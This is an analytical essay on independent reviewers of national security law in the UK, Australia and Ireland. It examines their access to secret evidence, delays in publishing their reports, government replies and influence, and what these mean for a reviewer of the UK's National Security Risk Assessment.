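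Strong powers of access have not always led to prompt publication or a serious response. Anderson recorded that the first Monitor, Bret Walker, submitted his second report in December 2012 and that the prime minister released it only in May 2013, on the day of the federal budget. Walker complained in his next report that there had been "no apparent response" to any of his 21 recommendations from the year before.

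The law now sets a tighter deadline for publication. As of 2018, the attorney-general had to present an annual report to each House within 15 of its sitting days, which could take months because parliament does not sit every week. The limit is now 15 sitting days or 30 calendar days, whichever is sooner, according to the *Annual Reports* page on the INSLM's website. The 2025 amendments set the same limit for reviews that the Monitor starts himself and those that the law requires. The *Annual Report 2024-25* came out on 23 January 2026.

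The record on replies has improved but is still uneven. The Attorney-General's Department's *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor* page links to eight published replies, on subjects including secrecy offences, control orders and the sentencing of children for terrorism. On another page, *Reports of the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM)*, the department says that the other reports either made no recommendations that required a reply, or made ones that the government had considered or that later laws had overtaken. That may be true in every case, but readers may find no published explanation of why the government rejected a particular recommendation.

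### A new office in Ireland

Ireland created its Independent Examiner of Security Legislation through the *Policing, Security and Community Safety Act 2024*. The Examiner must review certain security laws every year and the rest at least once every three years. The Examiner reports to the Taoiseach, the Irish prime minister, normally within three months of the end of the year. The Taoiseach must lay the report before both Houses as soon as practicable.

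The Irish office began work in April 2025 under George Birmingham, a former High Court judge. Although an Act of parliament had created his job, he still had to agree with the security agencies and departments how they would share sensitive information with him. The Irish Examiner's *Ireland's first national security watchdog begins his term in office* reported that he was contacting them to settle these procedures and setting up safeguards for the information.

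His first annual report, published in April 2026, warned about lone attackers and hostile states, according to the Irish Times' *Ireland at risk of 'lone wolf' attacks and Islamist terrorism* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *Government welcomes security watchdog's recommendations on surveillance* reports that the government later welcomed, in an official response, his recommendation for legal safeguards when the authorities consider surveillance of lawyers, journalists or politicians. This is an encouraging start, but one report is too little evidence to show how the office would cope with an agency that refused to cooperate.

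### Whether the lack of legal powers matters

Hall thinks the British Reviewer is better off without the Australian Monitor's powers. He debated the question in November 2022 with James Renwick, a former Monitor, who cited the Monitor's statutory powers and the legal deadline for publishing the Monitor's reports as advantages of the Australian model. Hall replied in the barristers' magazine Counsel.

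Hall argued that the government already knows that Parliament, the media and the public would react strongly if officials stopped giving the Reviewer sensitive information. Parliament would have to define any powers it wrote into law, which could tempt a government to define the Reviewer's remit narrowly too. Officials might also start refusing informal requests on the grounds that no formal demand obliged them to answer. Hall pointed out that the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary body that oversees the intelligence agencies, has statutory powers but had still complained of poor cooperation.

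The concern about narrow remits is reasonable, and the Australian exclusion of agencies' priorities and resources supports it. The committee's experience is weaker evidence. It shows that legal powers do not guarantee cooperation, but the committee might have received even less without them. Lawmakers can also give a reviewer a legal right and hope it is never needed. Renwick had the power to summon officials, but he did not have to summon every official he wanted to talk to.

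Hall limited his argument to a country where "custom and practice" and the reputations of earlier reviewers had already established the role. In 2014, Anderson similarly called full statutory backing logical but "perhaps not pressing". Both were describing an office that had existed for decades, whereas a new reviewer of the NSRA would have no such custom to rely on and no predecessors whose conduct could reassure officials.

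Access that depends on trust can also fail if officials give a false account. ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) reports that MI5 maintained in sworn testimony that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a man accused of attacking his partner was its informant. In fact, an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that he was. In July 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, found that MI5 had misled three courts and had missed chances to correct the error because of "systemic failures".

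Hall could fairly reply that formal procedures had not prevented this, since the witnesses were under oath, but it still gives little reason to rely on trust. A reviewer should read the records that officials made at the time as well as listen to their later explanations, as Anderson did in 2012 when he moved from briefings to complete files. Public pressure got him those files because he could tell that the briefings were inadequate, and it would not have helped if they had been convincing but wrong.

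### What a reviewer of the NSRA would need to see

To test an entry properly, a reviewer would need to see the data and models behind the scores, the scenarios officials considered and rejected, and the advice of anyone who disagreed. The table gives a rough judgment, based on experience with the terrorism post, of how much of this material a reviewer would see by custom.

| Material | Who probably holds it | What custom would probably deliver | What the law could add |
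|---|---|---|---|
| Current entries and scores | Cabinet Office and risk owners | Nearly everything | Little |
| Earlier drafts and rejected scenarios | Risk owners | Papers the reviewer knows about | A duty to keep drafts and list them |
| Dissenting advice | Expert panels and scientific advisers | Interviews and a seat at meetings | Protection for people who disclose it |
| Data and models | Departments, agencies and companies | Whatever government already has | A power to demand the rest |
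| British intelligence behind attack scores | Intelligence agencies | Briefings, and files if the agencies trust the reviewer | A right to see the files and to know about any gaps |
| Intelligence from allies | British agencies, on the ally's terms | Material the ally agrees to share | A right to know that something is missing |

The easiest request would be for a seat at the meetings where outside experts challenge the scores. Hall's attendance at the Proscription Review Group is a close precedent, and the arrangement would place little burden on the government. The reviewer would hear objections before officials condensed them to a sentence in the minutes, and would know whom to interview afterwards.

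Earlier drafts are harder to obtain, because a reviewer may not know that a rejected scenario existed and the department may have deleted the draft. Officials now revise the NSRA continuously, so they may replace old text without meaning to hide it. A legal duty to keep each old version, with the reasons for the change and any recorded dissent, would therefore be more useful than a power to punish people who refuse to hand over drafts.

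The number of departments involved is another reason to put some access into law. The terrorism Reviewer deals with many bodies, but the Home Office has hosted the post for decades and its officials know what to expect. Different departments assess the risks to electricity, health, food and transport. If each negotiated its own terms, the most defensive could give the reviewer the least material. Parliament could avoid this by placing a short, general duty on every risk owner to provide whatever the reviewer reasonably considers relevant. This broad wording would also reduce the danger Hall sees in a detailed list of powers.

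Private companies also hold some of the evidence. An electricity company may know how long it would take to replace damaged transformers but have told the government only part of what it knows. A reviewer's good relations with civil servants would not oblige the company to share the rest. Australia's Act solves this by allowing the Monitor to demand information from any person, not just officials. A British reviewer might rarely need this power, but custom could not replace it.

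British law cannot force an ally to share its intelligence. If an American agency supplied the evidence behind an attack score on condition that only certain people could read it, the UK might have to choose between refusing the reviewer access and risking the loss of future intelligence. The 2012 dispute was about disclosure in open court, and an ally might object much less to one vetted person reading a file in a secure room. The Australian Act defines operationally sensitive information to include material from a foreign government that does not consent to its publication, and it requires the Monitor to hear in private any evidence that discloses such information. It does not specify whether an ally's objection would be a reasonable excuse for refusing to hand the material over.

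If an ally does refuse, officials could still tell the reviewer that the material exists and which score depends on it. The reviewer could then ask them to score the risk again without it. If the score stayed the same, the missing intelligence would matter little to the review. If it fell from 4 to 2, the reviewer would know that the entry rested largely on evidence he or she could not check.

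## Publishing conclusions drawn from secret evidence

*The Terrorism Acts in 2011* (Anderson, 2012) relied "to a significant extent" on secret papers and confidential conversations. Anderson still wrote only one version, so the public could read the same text as the Home Secretary. A reviewer of the NSRA would presumably want to write a single version wherever possible.

### From the Reviewer's draft to Parliament

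*Terrorism Act 2006, Section 36* (2006) requires the Reviewer to send a report to the Home Secretary as soon as reasonably practicable after finishing a review. Officials check it for factual mistakes and for anything that would damage security, and ministers get a few days to prepare for its criticisms. The Home Secretary then lays the report before both Houses. MPs can collect copies from the Vote Office, and the government publishes the report online.

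Until July 2012 the only rule on timing was that the Home Secretary had to lay a report before Parliament "on receiving" it. Anderson looked into what this meant while waiting for ministers to publish one of his reports on control orders. He found that James Brokenshire, then the security minister, had promised MPs in June 2011 that reports would come out "on receipt or promptly". Anderson concluded that ministers should never delay a report for political reasons or to manage the news.

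Two weeks after he published this, the exception for criminal proceedings came into force. The exception makes sense because reviewers often discuss cases that have not yet come to trial. But the Home Secretary makes the decision herself, and anyone outside government would find it hard to tell whether a trial was the real reason for a delay.

Section 36 requires ministers to lay a copy of the report they received and gives them no power to delete anything, so the Reviewer formally controls the wording. In practice, a Reviewer could hardly ignore an official who warned that a sentence would expose an informant, so the two sides have to agree on the wording. If they couldn't, the government could delay the report and the Reviewer could complain publicly, but the Act doesn't determine who would prevail.

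In 2014 Anderson asked the government to consider adding rules on removing sensitive text and a deadline for publication, as he recalls in *Shades of Independent Review*. Section 36 still has neither. The minister makes the final decision on deletions only for state-threats reports, and she must disclose that she has made them.

Some of the Reviewer's special reports have less protection, because no Act requires ministers to publish them. In September 2014 the coalition parties could not agree whether to bring back a power to move terrorism suspects away from their home areas, so they asked Anderson, who reported six days later. His report was so highly classified that the Home Office refused to publish even a redacted version, and in 2017 it was still the only one of his reports that the public had not seen in any form. Anderson regretted this partly because a Reviewer may need to show that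 their advice was politically neutral and based on evidence. A reviewer of the NSRA who had no legal right to publication could regularly end up in this position.

### How long publication takes

In his February 2014 lecture, Anderson said that ministers had always published his reports within three weeks of receiving them. *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* (Anderson, 2014), the journal version published that July, changed this to three to six weeks. Officials used the time for security checks, briefing ministers and printing.

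Hall's timetable is slower. He normally delivers a draft in November and expects the government to publish it early the next year. In his report on 2024, he regretted that the previous two came out as late as November 2024 and July 2025. If he delivered both drafts in the usual month, the government had the first for about a year and the second for about eight months. The second was out of date in places when it was published. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) described a Bill on protecting public venues from terrorist attacks as still before Parliament, although it had become law in April.

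Readers wait much longer than this for an account of any year, because the Reviewer starts writing only after the year has ended. The table shows the whole delay. Its dates come from the Reviewer's reports and website, including *The Terrorism Acts in 2011* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2012), and from home secretaries' statements to Parliament, such as *Terrorism Legislation (Annual Report)* (May, 2014), *Review of Terrorism Legislation* (Rudd, 2016), *Review of Terrorism Legislation Debate* (Rudd, 2018) and *Operation of the Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Cooper, 2025).

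| Year reviewed | Reviewer | Publication | Months since the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Anderson | 27 June 2012 | 6 |
| 2013 | Anderson | 22 July 2014 | 7 |
| 2014 | Anderson | 17 September 2015 | 9 |
| 2015 | Anderson | 1 December 2016 | 11 |
| 2016 | Hill | 25 January 2018 | 13 |
| 2022 | Hall | November 2024 | 23 |
| 2023 | Hall | 15 July 2025 | 18 |
| 2024 | Hall | 29 April 2026 | 16 |

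Late statistics explain little of the recent delay. Anderson timed his 2012 report to use Home Office figures published on 14 June, and the report came out 13 days later. The figures for 2024 were published on 13 March 2025, but the report that used them took another 13 months.

Extra work is a more likely cause of the delays. Anderson's annual reports began to slip in 2015 and 2016, when he was also writing two large reports on surveillance. Hall completed three special reports in the first half of 2025 while holding both reviewing posts and practising as a barrister. The extra work doesn't explain why finished drafts went unpublished for so long. Hall gave no reason when he expressed his regret. The 2024 general election and change of government may have held up the report on 2022.

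A report can take months to publish even when the government redacts nothing. Anderson finished a report on deporting terrorism suspects in February 2017. When Rudd released it that July, she confirmed that the government had made no redactions (Rudd, 2017, *Publications*).

Even a delay of an hour or two can cause suspicion. On the morning in 2015 when the government published *A Question of Trust*, Downing Street twice postponed the release. The Conservative backbencher David Davis called this an attempt to limit MPs' informed questioning of the Home Secretary (*David Davis criticises the Government’s attempts to delay the Anderson Report*).

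Long delays would be a serious problem for a review of the NSRA. The last three editions of the public register came out about 18 months apart, so a reviewer who took as long as Hall would often be criticising an edition that officials had already replaced. If a reviewer had spotted the mistaken water infrastructure score in January 2025 and taken 18 months to publish, the report would have come out in the same month that officials corrected the score.

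Shorter reports can come out much faster. Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Reports* lists Hall's investigation, published in July 2023, of how police used port powers on one traveller, Ernest Moret, at St Pancras station that April. Hall's report on whether that autumn's pro-Palestine marches showed a need for new terrorism laws came out in November, while the marches were still in the news. A reviewer of the NSRA could likewise report on single entries as soon as each report was ready, and keep the annual report for problems that affect the whole assessment.

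### Explaining a judgment without revealing the evidence

Hall calls published statistics the "lifeblood" of his annual reports. These figures let readers check a claim without seeing anyone's file. In his report on 2023, for example, he showed that charges connected with banned organisations rose from 3 in the first nine months of the year to 10 in the last three months, after Hamas attacked Israel. Reviewers can also get more figures released. Anderson twice had to obtain the numbers of terrorism convictions and acquittals in Northern Ireland directly from the courts service. After he recommended publishing them regularly, officials started collating them for release.

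A reviewer of the NSRA could publish how many entries he or she had examined, how many scores seemed too low and how many rested on weak evidence. This would work best for large groups of risks. If the assessment contained only two entries on a certain kind of attack, saying that one was badly wrong would reveal quite a lot.

Publishing anonymised cases lets readers see more of the reasoning. In 2016 the government asked Anderson whether the intelligence agencies needed "bulk powers", which let them collect data in large quantities, including data about people they do not suspect of anything. His team questioned 85 intelligence officials about 60 cases, checked their accounts against intelligence reports written at the time, and published a summary of each case. Anderson concluded that the operational case was proven for three of the powers, and distinct but not yet proven for the fourth,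 large-scale hacking into equipment. He left Parliament to decide whether the powers were proportionate.

It would help if a reviewer of the NSRA graded conclusions in this way, since the evidence for some risks is much better than for others. The cases might be harder to disguise than intelligence operations. There are many operations, so a summary can conceal which one it describes by leaving out names and places, but only a few sites in the country may be important enough for their failure to cause a national emergency.

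Sometimes the Reviewer can publish only a conclusion and the reasoning that follows from it. Hall's report on 2024, for example, discusses the ban on Terrorgram, an online network of extreme right-wing propagandists. The government could ban it only if it was an organisation, which is hard to show for people who may know each other only through the material they share. Hall reports officials' assessment that Terrorgram had a core leadership that directed and coordinated its propaganda, but he doesn't describe any intelligence behind it. He then points out that, without a central leadership, the government would have needed an even more novel idea of what an organisation is.

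Readers of this passage can follow the legal argument and see which fact it depends on, but they cannot check that fact. Hall also uses public evidence where he has it, mentioning that the man who attacked a gay bar in Bratislava in 2022 credited Terrorgram in his manifesto.

A conclusion published without its evidence is less reliable if the Reviewer has missed something. In his report on 2023, Hall wrote that he saw no evidence of officials applying terrorism laws clumsily or with bias. He also disclosed that the government had written guidance on distinguishing an organisation's acts from those of individuals. He learned of it only when it emerged in a legal challenge to a ban. The group that advises on bans, whose meetings he had been attending for years, had not known about it either. Hall thought the guidance did little more than raise common-sense questions, so no harm seems to have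 come of it. But if a Reviewer can miss a document that bears directly on meetings he attends, a reviewer of the much larger NSRA could easily miss one too.

The Reviewer can put anything that cannot be disguised into a classified annex or a private letter. The UK government's terms of reference for Hall's 2025 review of state threats, *Independent Review of Legislation to Address State-Based Security Threats to the UK*, allowed him to write an annex if he needed to refer to classified information. Anderson made 125 recommendations in *A Question of Trust* and sent one privately to the Prime Minister. He disclosed this, so readers know they have seen nearly all of his advice.

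The balance was different when Anderson assessed how MI5 and the police had handled intelligence before the 2017 terrorist attacks in London and Manchester. Anderson (2017) explained in *Statement by David Anderson Q.C. on publication of his Report* that he had examined nine highly classified internal reviews totalling 1,150 pages. The public received his report, and the Prime Minister also received a highly classified letter.

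An annex makes it easier for a reviewer to be frank, but also for ministers to hide embarrassing material. As a safeguard, the reviewer could decide what goes into the annex and publish the number of recommendations it contains.

In 2015, Anderson found another way to warn Parliament about a secret document, after the Home Office showed him a draft Bill on extremism that alarmed him. He wrote frankly to the Home Secretary in private, and in his public report he listed 15 questions for MPs to ask if the government introduced such a Bill, which it never did. A similar list would suit the NSRA, because a reviewer could direct MPs towards a weak assumption without confirming what officials had assumed.

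### A solar storm and a released pathogen

Severe space weather would be one of the easiest risks to report on. Suppose a reviewer found that the official scenario allowed two weeks for replacing damaged transformers, but the engineers who would do the work expected it to take two months. The reviewer could publish both estimates, the evidence for each and the effect on the impact score. Only a few details would have to stay secret, such as which sites in the electricity network are most important.

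MPs could then ask other engineers who was right. If the reviewer had misunderstood the problem, somebody would probably notice.

Conclusions about a deliberately released pathogen are much harder to publish. If the reviewer found a serious gap in the country's defences, naming the gap would help an attacker exploit it, and even a vague description might show an attacker where to look. The table compares what a reviewer could probably publish in the two cases.

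| Subject | Severe space weather | Deliberately released pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Nearly all of it | The general type of attack and its rough effects |
| Evidence | Data, models and experts' disagreements | How strong the evidence is, and whether officials withheld any |
| Weakness in the plans | A full description, without the most vulnerable sites | At most, that a serious weakness exists |
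| Recommendations | The full text | The number in the classified annex and the date for completing them |
| Later progress | Evidence that outsiders can check | The reviewer's opinion on whether the weakness remains |

In the pathogen case, Parliament would have to trust the reviewer's judgement about whether the gap was real, how serious it was and whether the secret remedy would work. MPs could not ask another scientist for a second opinion, so a mistake by the reviewer might go unnoticed for years.

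Parliament has accepted a judgment on similar terms before. In his unpublished report of 2014, Anderson recommended restoring the power to relocate terrorism suspects. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had consistently opposed relocation, but reluctantly accepted his judgment that the changing threat justified it. However, the committee also had some public evidence. Nobody had absconded while relocated under the old control orders, and two suspects absconded after the power ended. There might be no similar public evidence about a pathogen that nobody has released.

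The reviewer would also have to be careful about what an omission revealed. If every annual report stated that there was no serious gap in the defences against biological attack, and one year's report did not, attackers could infer that there was now a serious gap. The reviewer could avoid this by giving a single verdict on all the malicious risks together, for example that preparations for at least one of them were seriously inadequate. The drawback is that MPs, like attackers, would not know which risk the verdict referred to.

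The reviewer could publish more once officials had closed the gap, provided that the details would not help someone find another. If the gap was still open after the agreed date, the reviewer could tell Parliament that a recommendation in the annex was overdue, without describing the recommendation.

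## Government replies and the Reviewer's effect on decisions

Ministers have no legal duty to answer the Reviewer, because *Terrorism Act 2006, Section 36* does not mention a reply. Home secretaries reply by custom, usually in a letter to the Reviewer that they also present to Parliament.

A home secretary who ignored a recommendation and never said why would break no law, so the model is not "comply or explain". By contrast, Part 2 of the Climate Change Act 2008, *The Committee on Climate Change*, requires ministers to respond to the committee's progress report by 15 October each year. In 2023 they needed a statutory order, *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023), to extend that deadline by 16 days.

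### How long replies take

When Cooper laid Hall's report on 2023 before Parliament, she promised to respond formally "in due course". The table shows how long a formal response can take. The earlier dates come from Anderson's 2014 lecture, the Reviewer's website and the replies themselves: Home Office (2013), Home Office (2018), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Government response to Terrorism Acts in 2018 Report* (2020) and the Home Office's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2022). The later dates come from Cleverly's *Operation of the Terrorism Acts in 2021* (2024), the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2024), Mahmood's *Terrorism Legislation* (2025) and the government's page for the *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2025).

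| Year reviewed | Report published | Reply | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | June 2012 | March 2013 | About 9 months |
| 2012 | July 2013 | November 2013 | About 4 months |
| 2016 | 25 January 2018 | September 2018 | About 8 months |
| 2018 | 19 March 2020 | 22 October 2020 | 217 days |
| 2019 | 24 March 2021 | February 2022 | About 11 months |
| 2021 | 7 March 2023 | 27 February 2024 | 357 days |
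| 2022 | 28 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | Same day |
| 2023 | 15 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 149 days |
| 2024 (state threats) | 16 December 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Same day |
| 2024 (terrorism) | 29 April 2026 | Apparently none by early December 2026 | More than 7 months so far |

The same-day replies may only show that ministers held back the report until their reply was ready. The government probably had Hall's draft report on 2022 for about a year before it replied, and its reply to his report on 2023 probably also came about a year after it received the draft.

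Slow replies also make it harder for the Reviewer to follow up. Hall's draft on 2022 was due in November 2023, three months before the government answered his report on 2021, so he would have had to finish it without knowing what ministers thought of the previous one. Ministers have apparently still not answered his report of April 2026, and since Hall left the post in November, Jones will probably have to press them for a reply.

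The Home Office took nine months to answer Anderson's 140-page report of June 2012, and its reply was nine pages long. Some delay is understandable, because the Home Office has to consult the police and other departments, but Anderson found that the Treasury always answered his reports on asset freezing within weeks. In January 2014 the Joint Committee on Human Rights also criticised the quality of the Home Office's replies to him.

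### What the government promised in December 2025

Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, answered Hall's report on 2023 in the Home Office's *Response to the 2023 annual report* (2025). She counted ten recommendations, of which she accepted seven, partly accepted two and rejected one. The table summarises her answers.

| Hall's recommendation | The Home Secretary's answer |
|---|---|
| Meet the Chancellor and Foreign Secretary about terrorism law and humanitarian aid | Accepted, adding that they already work together |
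| Consult a group of charities, banks and officials about possible reforms | Acknowledged the recommendation's significance |
| Publish figures on special powers to arrest and search released offenders | Officials will help police start collecting data and hope to publish it later |
| Resume publishing figures on sentence lengths | Officials are working on it and will send an update |
| Resolve how port powers apply to x-rays | Accepted; officials are exploring a change to the code of practice |
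| Consider safeguards for phones that police keep after port stops | Accepted; officials are considering the questions |
| Let judges decide whether old offences were connected to terrorism | Accepted for some purposes, rejected for lie-detector tests |
| Consider a new law on people who create terrorist chatbots | The department will include this in its work on AI legislation |
| Issue no new restrictions on terrorism suspects until legal aid is fixed | Rejected, with a promise to review past legal aid decisions |
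| Use special case-management forms in Northern Ireland terrorism trials | Northern Ireland's Department of Justice accepts this and will consider it alongside wider reforms |

Mahmood promised only further work in six of her answers, on the two sets of figures, x-rays, phones, chatbots and case-management forms, and gave no completion dates. She had no category for deferred recommendations, and a reader who saw only the total of seven acceptances would probably think that more had been settled.

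The figures on released offenders are a good test of whether the government acts on recommendations it has accepted. Parliament created the powers over these offenders in 2022, after released terrorist offenders carried out attacks at Fishmongers' Hall and in Streatham. In his report of April 2026, Hall regretted that the government had still not published the figures, despite its commitment to do so. The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026), published that October, lists its main changes as separate figures for the banned group Palestine Action and revised ethnicity categories. The list does not include figures on these powers or the return of figures on sentence lengths.

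The Home Office had not got much further with x-rays by April. Hall reported that it was still trying to find out who x-rays freight and in what circumstances, before deciding whether this counts as an examination under the port powers. Only four months had passed since the reply, so it is too early to say the promise was broken.

Some older promises have gone much longer without legislation. An earlier government agreed to consider making it easier for police to demand the PIN codes of suspects' phones, but Hall found no progress towards legislation. Ministers also accepted that they should reform temporary exclusion orders, which control how British terrorism suspects return from abroad. Hall had pointed out in many reports that a suspect can stay overseas until the order runs out, but ministers had still not proposed a change in the law.

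Other recommendations have had a clear effect. In his report covering 2021, Hall suggested a new court order to divert children from terrorism, and ministers put youth diversion orders into the Crime and Policing Bill. They also used the Bill to take up his proposals on seizing the flags of banned groups and on displays of support for such groups in prison. The Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) credits him with helping to shape the diversion orders. It also says his recommendation led to the new power against state-linked bodies, which became law about 14 months after he proposed it.

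Mahmood rejected only one of the ten recommendations outright, the one on legal aid, which would have restricted ministers. But the changes to phone PINs and exclusion orders would have given the government more power, and neither has happened. Perhaps having a suitable Bill already going through Parliament helps a recommendation more than offering ministers more power does.

The rejection was also one of the more informative parts of the letter, because readers can follow the disagreement and decide who is right, which they can't do with a promise of an update. Hall wanted ministers to stop imposing restrictions on new suspects until those suspects could get legal aid to challenge them. Mahmood replied that national security could not wait for funding decisions, which an agency of the Ministry of Justice makes independently. Hall answered in his next report that the government could fix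 the problem if it wanted to. He understood that suspects in three cases since 2011 had been refused funding.

A quick reply can still leave recommendations unanswered. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, answered Hall's first report on state threats after five days, in the Home Office's *Government response to the report of the Independent Reviewer* (2025). Hall had made three recommendations, on publishing statistics, independent visits to people in custody, and protecting protest near sensitive sites. Jarvis called them "well considered" but did not say whether he accepted them. Hall had also asked the government to clarify how far the offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service extends, using the example of a taxi driver. Jarvis said he would keep it under review.

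### Why counting acceptances misleads

Anderson made 63 recommendations in his first three years and warned against judging his work by how many the government accepted. Some were for the police or the public. Others were long-term hopes, such as a complete review of terrorism law. He expected ministers to reject a few, including one that people arrested under the Terrorism Act should be able to apply for bail. The government did reject that one, but the question was already before the European Court of Human Rights.

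A count also leaves out the value of finding that a power works well and needs no change. It gives a meeting between ministers the same weight as a new law, so a reviewer could get a perfect score by asking for very little. The government's replies also don't always match what it does. Anderson noted that officials sometimes do more behind the scenes than they admit in a bland reply, and Hall's follow-up shows that they sometimes do less than the reply suggests.

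The law may change as a reviewer wanted for reasons other than the reviewer's advice. Between 2010 and 2012 the coalition government halved the maximum period of detention before charge, from 28 days to 14, and abolished a power to stop and search people without suspicion. It also replaced control orders with milder restrictions. These had a two-year limit, which Lord Carlile had recommended for control orders and which Anderson considered the most important of the liberalising changes in the new system. But Anderson attributed the reforms as a whole mainly to the two governing parties' manifestos. European court judgments had also forced ministers to act on stop and search.

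### How a Reviewer influences decisions

The Reviewer influences decisions most directly by giving officials advice they can simply follow. In his first term, Anderson made 12 recommendations on the Treasury's procedures for freezing suspects' assets, and the Treasury promptly accepted and carried out all of them. These were technical matters that attracted little public attention. He also commented privately on draft codes of practice and warned ministers about the practical effects of clauses they were considering for Bills. Outsiders can't measure this kind of influence because they don't see the advice.

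Reports can also affect the people who use the powers. Every counter-terrorism border officer Hall spoke to knew about his critical report on the Moret case. He thought officers used the power sparingly partly because they knew they might be criticised.

In Parliament, the Reviewer can give members facts they could not get themselves, as Anderson did in the 2012 debates on secret evidence. The Reviewer's *Evidence* page ranks giving evidence to committees second only to writing reports as a way to inform debate. Anderson found MPs less receptive on the most political questions, where they tended to quote whichever parts of his reports suited them.

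Courts also use the reports. Anderson counted more than 30 cases since 2003 that referred to a Reviewer's statistics, evidence or opinions. In a 2013 case about the definition of terrorism, for example, the Supreme Court said that his concerns about the definition deserved serious consideration.

The press mainly helps by getting ministers' attention. Anderson found that the government was quickest to attend to a problem when it knew he was about to discuss it in an interview.

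### The reform of port powers, 2011–2014

Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 allowed police to hold a traveller at a port for up to nine hours, without suspicion, to find out whether he or she was a terrorist. A traveller who refused to answer questions committed an offence. The coalition left this power out of the reforms it announced in 2011. The few people who had challenged it in court had generally lost.

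Anderson was struck by how broad the power was and how much ill-feeling it caused. In two successive annual reports he recommended a public consultation and a full review. Muslim groups were also pressing for reform, and Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, was supporting a challenge at the European Court of Human Rights. The Home Secretary eventually agreed to consult, but only on six changes, which she put into a Bill in 2013.

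Anderson thought the changes sensible but too limited. Police would still need no suspicion and could still compel people to answer, and they could start an interview before a solicitor arrived. In his July 2013 report he drew attention to police downloading and keeping the contents of travellers' phones without suspicion or a warrant, a practice he had been the first to publicise in earlier reports. The government added an amendment on this to the Bill, but most MPs and journalists still took little interest in port powers.

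That changed in mid-August, when police at Heathrow detained David Miranda, the partner of the journalist Glenn Greenwald. They thought he might be carrying top secret material that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. Broadcasters asked Anderson to explain the power 16 times in one day. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made recommendations on all the main issues. It agreed with Anderson that police should need suspicion for some of the more intrusive uses of the power, but not to stop someone. The Home Affairs Committee also took evidence on port powers, and Anderson sent it further proposals in November.

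Judges were also becoming more interested. The European Court had agreed in May to hear the challenge that Liberty supported. In August the High Court found the power compatible with human rights law, but recommended barring prosecutors from using answers that police had compelled people to give. The government was slow to take this up. In November the same court ruled in another case that a detained traveller could have a solicitor present during questioning. Police changed their practice and the government amended the Bill. Both sides in these cases had relied on the Reviewer's reports.

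The 2014 Act cut the maximum period from nine hours to six. It also required police to formally detain anyone they questioned for more than an hour, which gave the traveller more rights. Police still don't need any suspicion to stop someone. In 2019 the European Court criticised this because it makes officers harder to hold to account, and Hall agrees.

Police examined 35,004 people at ports in 2014 and 2,401 in Great Britain in 2024, but the reform does not explain the whole fall. Hall gives several other reasons, including better targeting and the time it takes to download modern phones. Examinations are now more intrusive in some respects, since police detain more than half of the people examined and search nearly everyone's phone.

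It is also hard to say how much of the reform was Anderson's doing. Before Miranda's detention, he had helped secure a consultation, six modest changes and an amendment on phones. Afterwards, publicity and court rulings put far more pressure on ministers. His main contribution may have been his earlier, detailed analysis of what was wrong with the power, which MPs and judges could use as soon as they became interested.

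### What academic evaluations have found

Most of this evidence comes from Anderson, who was assessing his own influence. He acknowledged in 2014 that it would be interesting for someone to test such claims over the previous 35 years. Blackbourn (2014), in *Evaluating the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*, had noted that research on how courts and Parliament scrutinised terrorism laws was growing, but that nobody had made a sustained attempt to evaluate the office of Reviewer or Carlile's performance in it.

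In a later study, Blackbourn and Walker examined the Reviewer's output and independence, the effects of significant initiatives, and relations with government, Parliament and the courts. They concluded that an independent expert adds something to the other ways of holding the government to account. Their judgment is well informed but not entirely detached, because Walker advised Anderson, and Anderson thanked both researchers for helping with the lecture in which he described his own influence.

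The broadest study is *Accountability and Review in the Counter-Terrorist State* (2019), by Blackbourn, de Londras and Morgan. For one chapter, *The Prevailing Approach to Review*, they analysed 24 interviews with people who had carried out or dealt with counter-terrorism reviews, including former home secretaries and Reviewers, civil servants, lawyers and campaigners. The interviews covered the purposes and values of review, how it works in practice, how the different reviewers relate to one another, and what effect they have.

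The University of Birmingham's *Research Findings* describes reviewers who compete as well as cooperate. The government recognises some and excludes others. Those it favours often see secret material, so people assume they understand terrorism better than other reviewers do. A Reviewer's influence may therefore depend partly on whether the government is willing to treat the office as important.

Interviews with 24 people can show how insiders think review affects decisions, but not what ministers would have done without it. To find that out, researchers would need to trace many recommendations to their results and compare them with similar problems that no Reviewer had raised. Until someone does this, the case for the Reviewer's influence rests mainly on individual episodes such as the reform of port powers.

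### Which routes a reviewer of the NSRA would have

The courts would be much less help to a reviewer of the NSRA. Port powers came before judges because people the police had stopped could argue that the stops were unlawful. If officials score the risk of a solar storm too low, they don't detain anyone or search anyone's phone, so there is rarely a person with a case to bring. Bereaved families might sue after a disaster, or a public inquiry might examine the assessment, as the Covid-19 Inquiry did, but by then it would be too late to prepare.

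The reviewer would probably have fewer allies too. Some travellers knew police had stopped them and had organisations to take up their complaints. The people who would suffer most in a long power failure don't know that they would. Local emergency planners, scientists and insurers might support the reviewer, but none has a personal grievance like the travellers'.

Direct advice looks more promising because much of the work on the NSRA is technical and out of the public eye, like the Treasury's asset-freezing procedures. Officials would have little reason to resist a recommendation to consult another group of engineers or correct a calculation. They might resist one that raised an impact score, because their department could then have to pay for spare transformers or larger stocks of medicine. Even if officials accepted every technical correction, the country could be no better prepared.

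Parliament could add some pressure, but it would need a regular occasion to do so because officials can revise the NSRA without a vote. A permanent select committee could question the reviewer each year and then call in the ministers responsible for any risk the reviewer thought they had neglected.

Journalists would probably pay attention only after something had gone wrong. Their attention might still be useful if the event was small and the reviewer had already published specific recommendations. For example, a day-long power cut in one region could draw attention to a report on the electricity network, as Miranda's detention did to Anderson's work on port powers.

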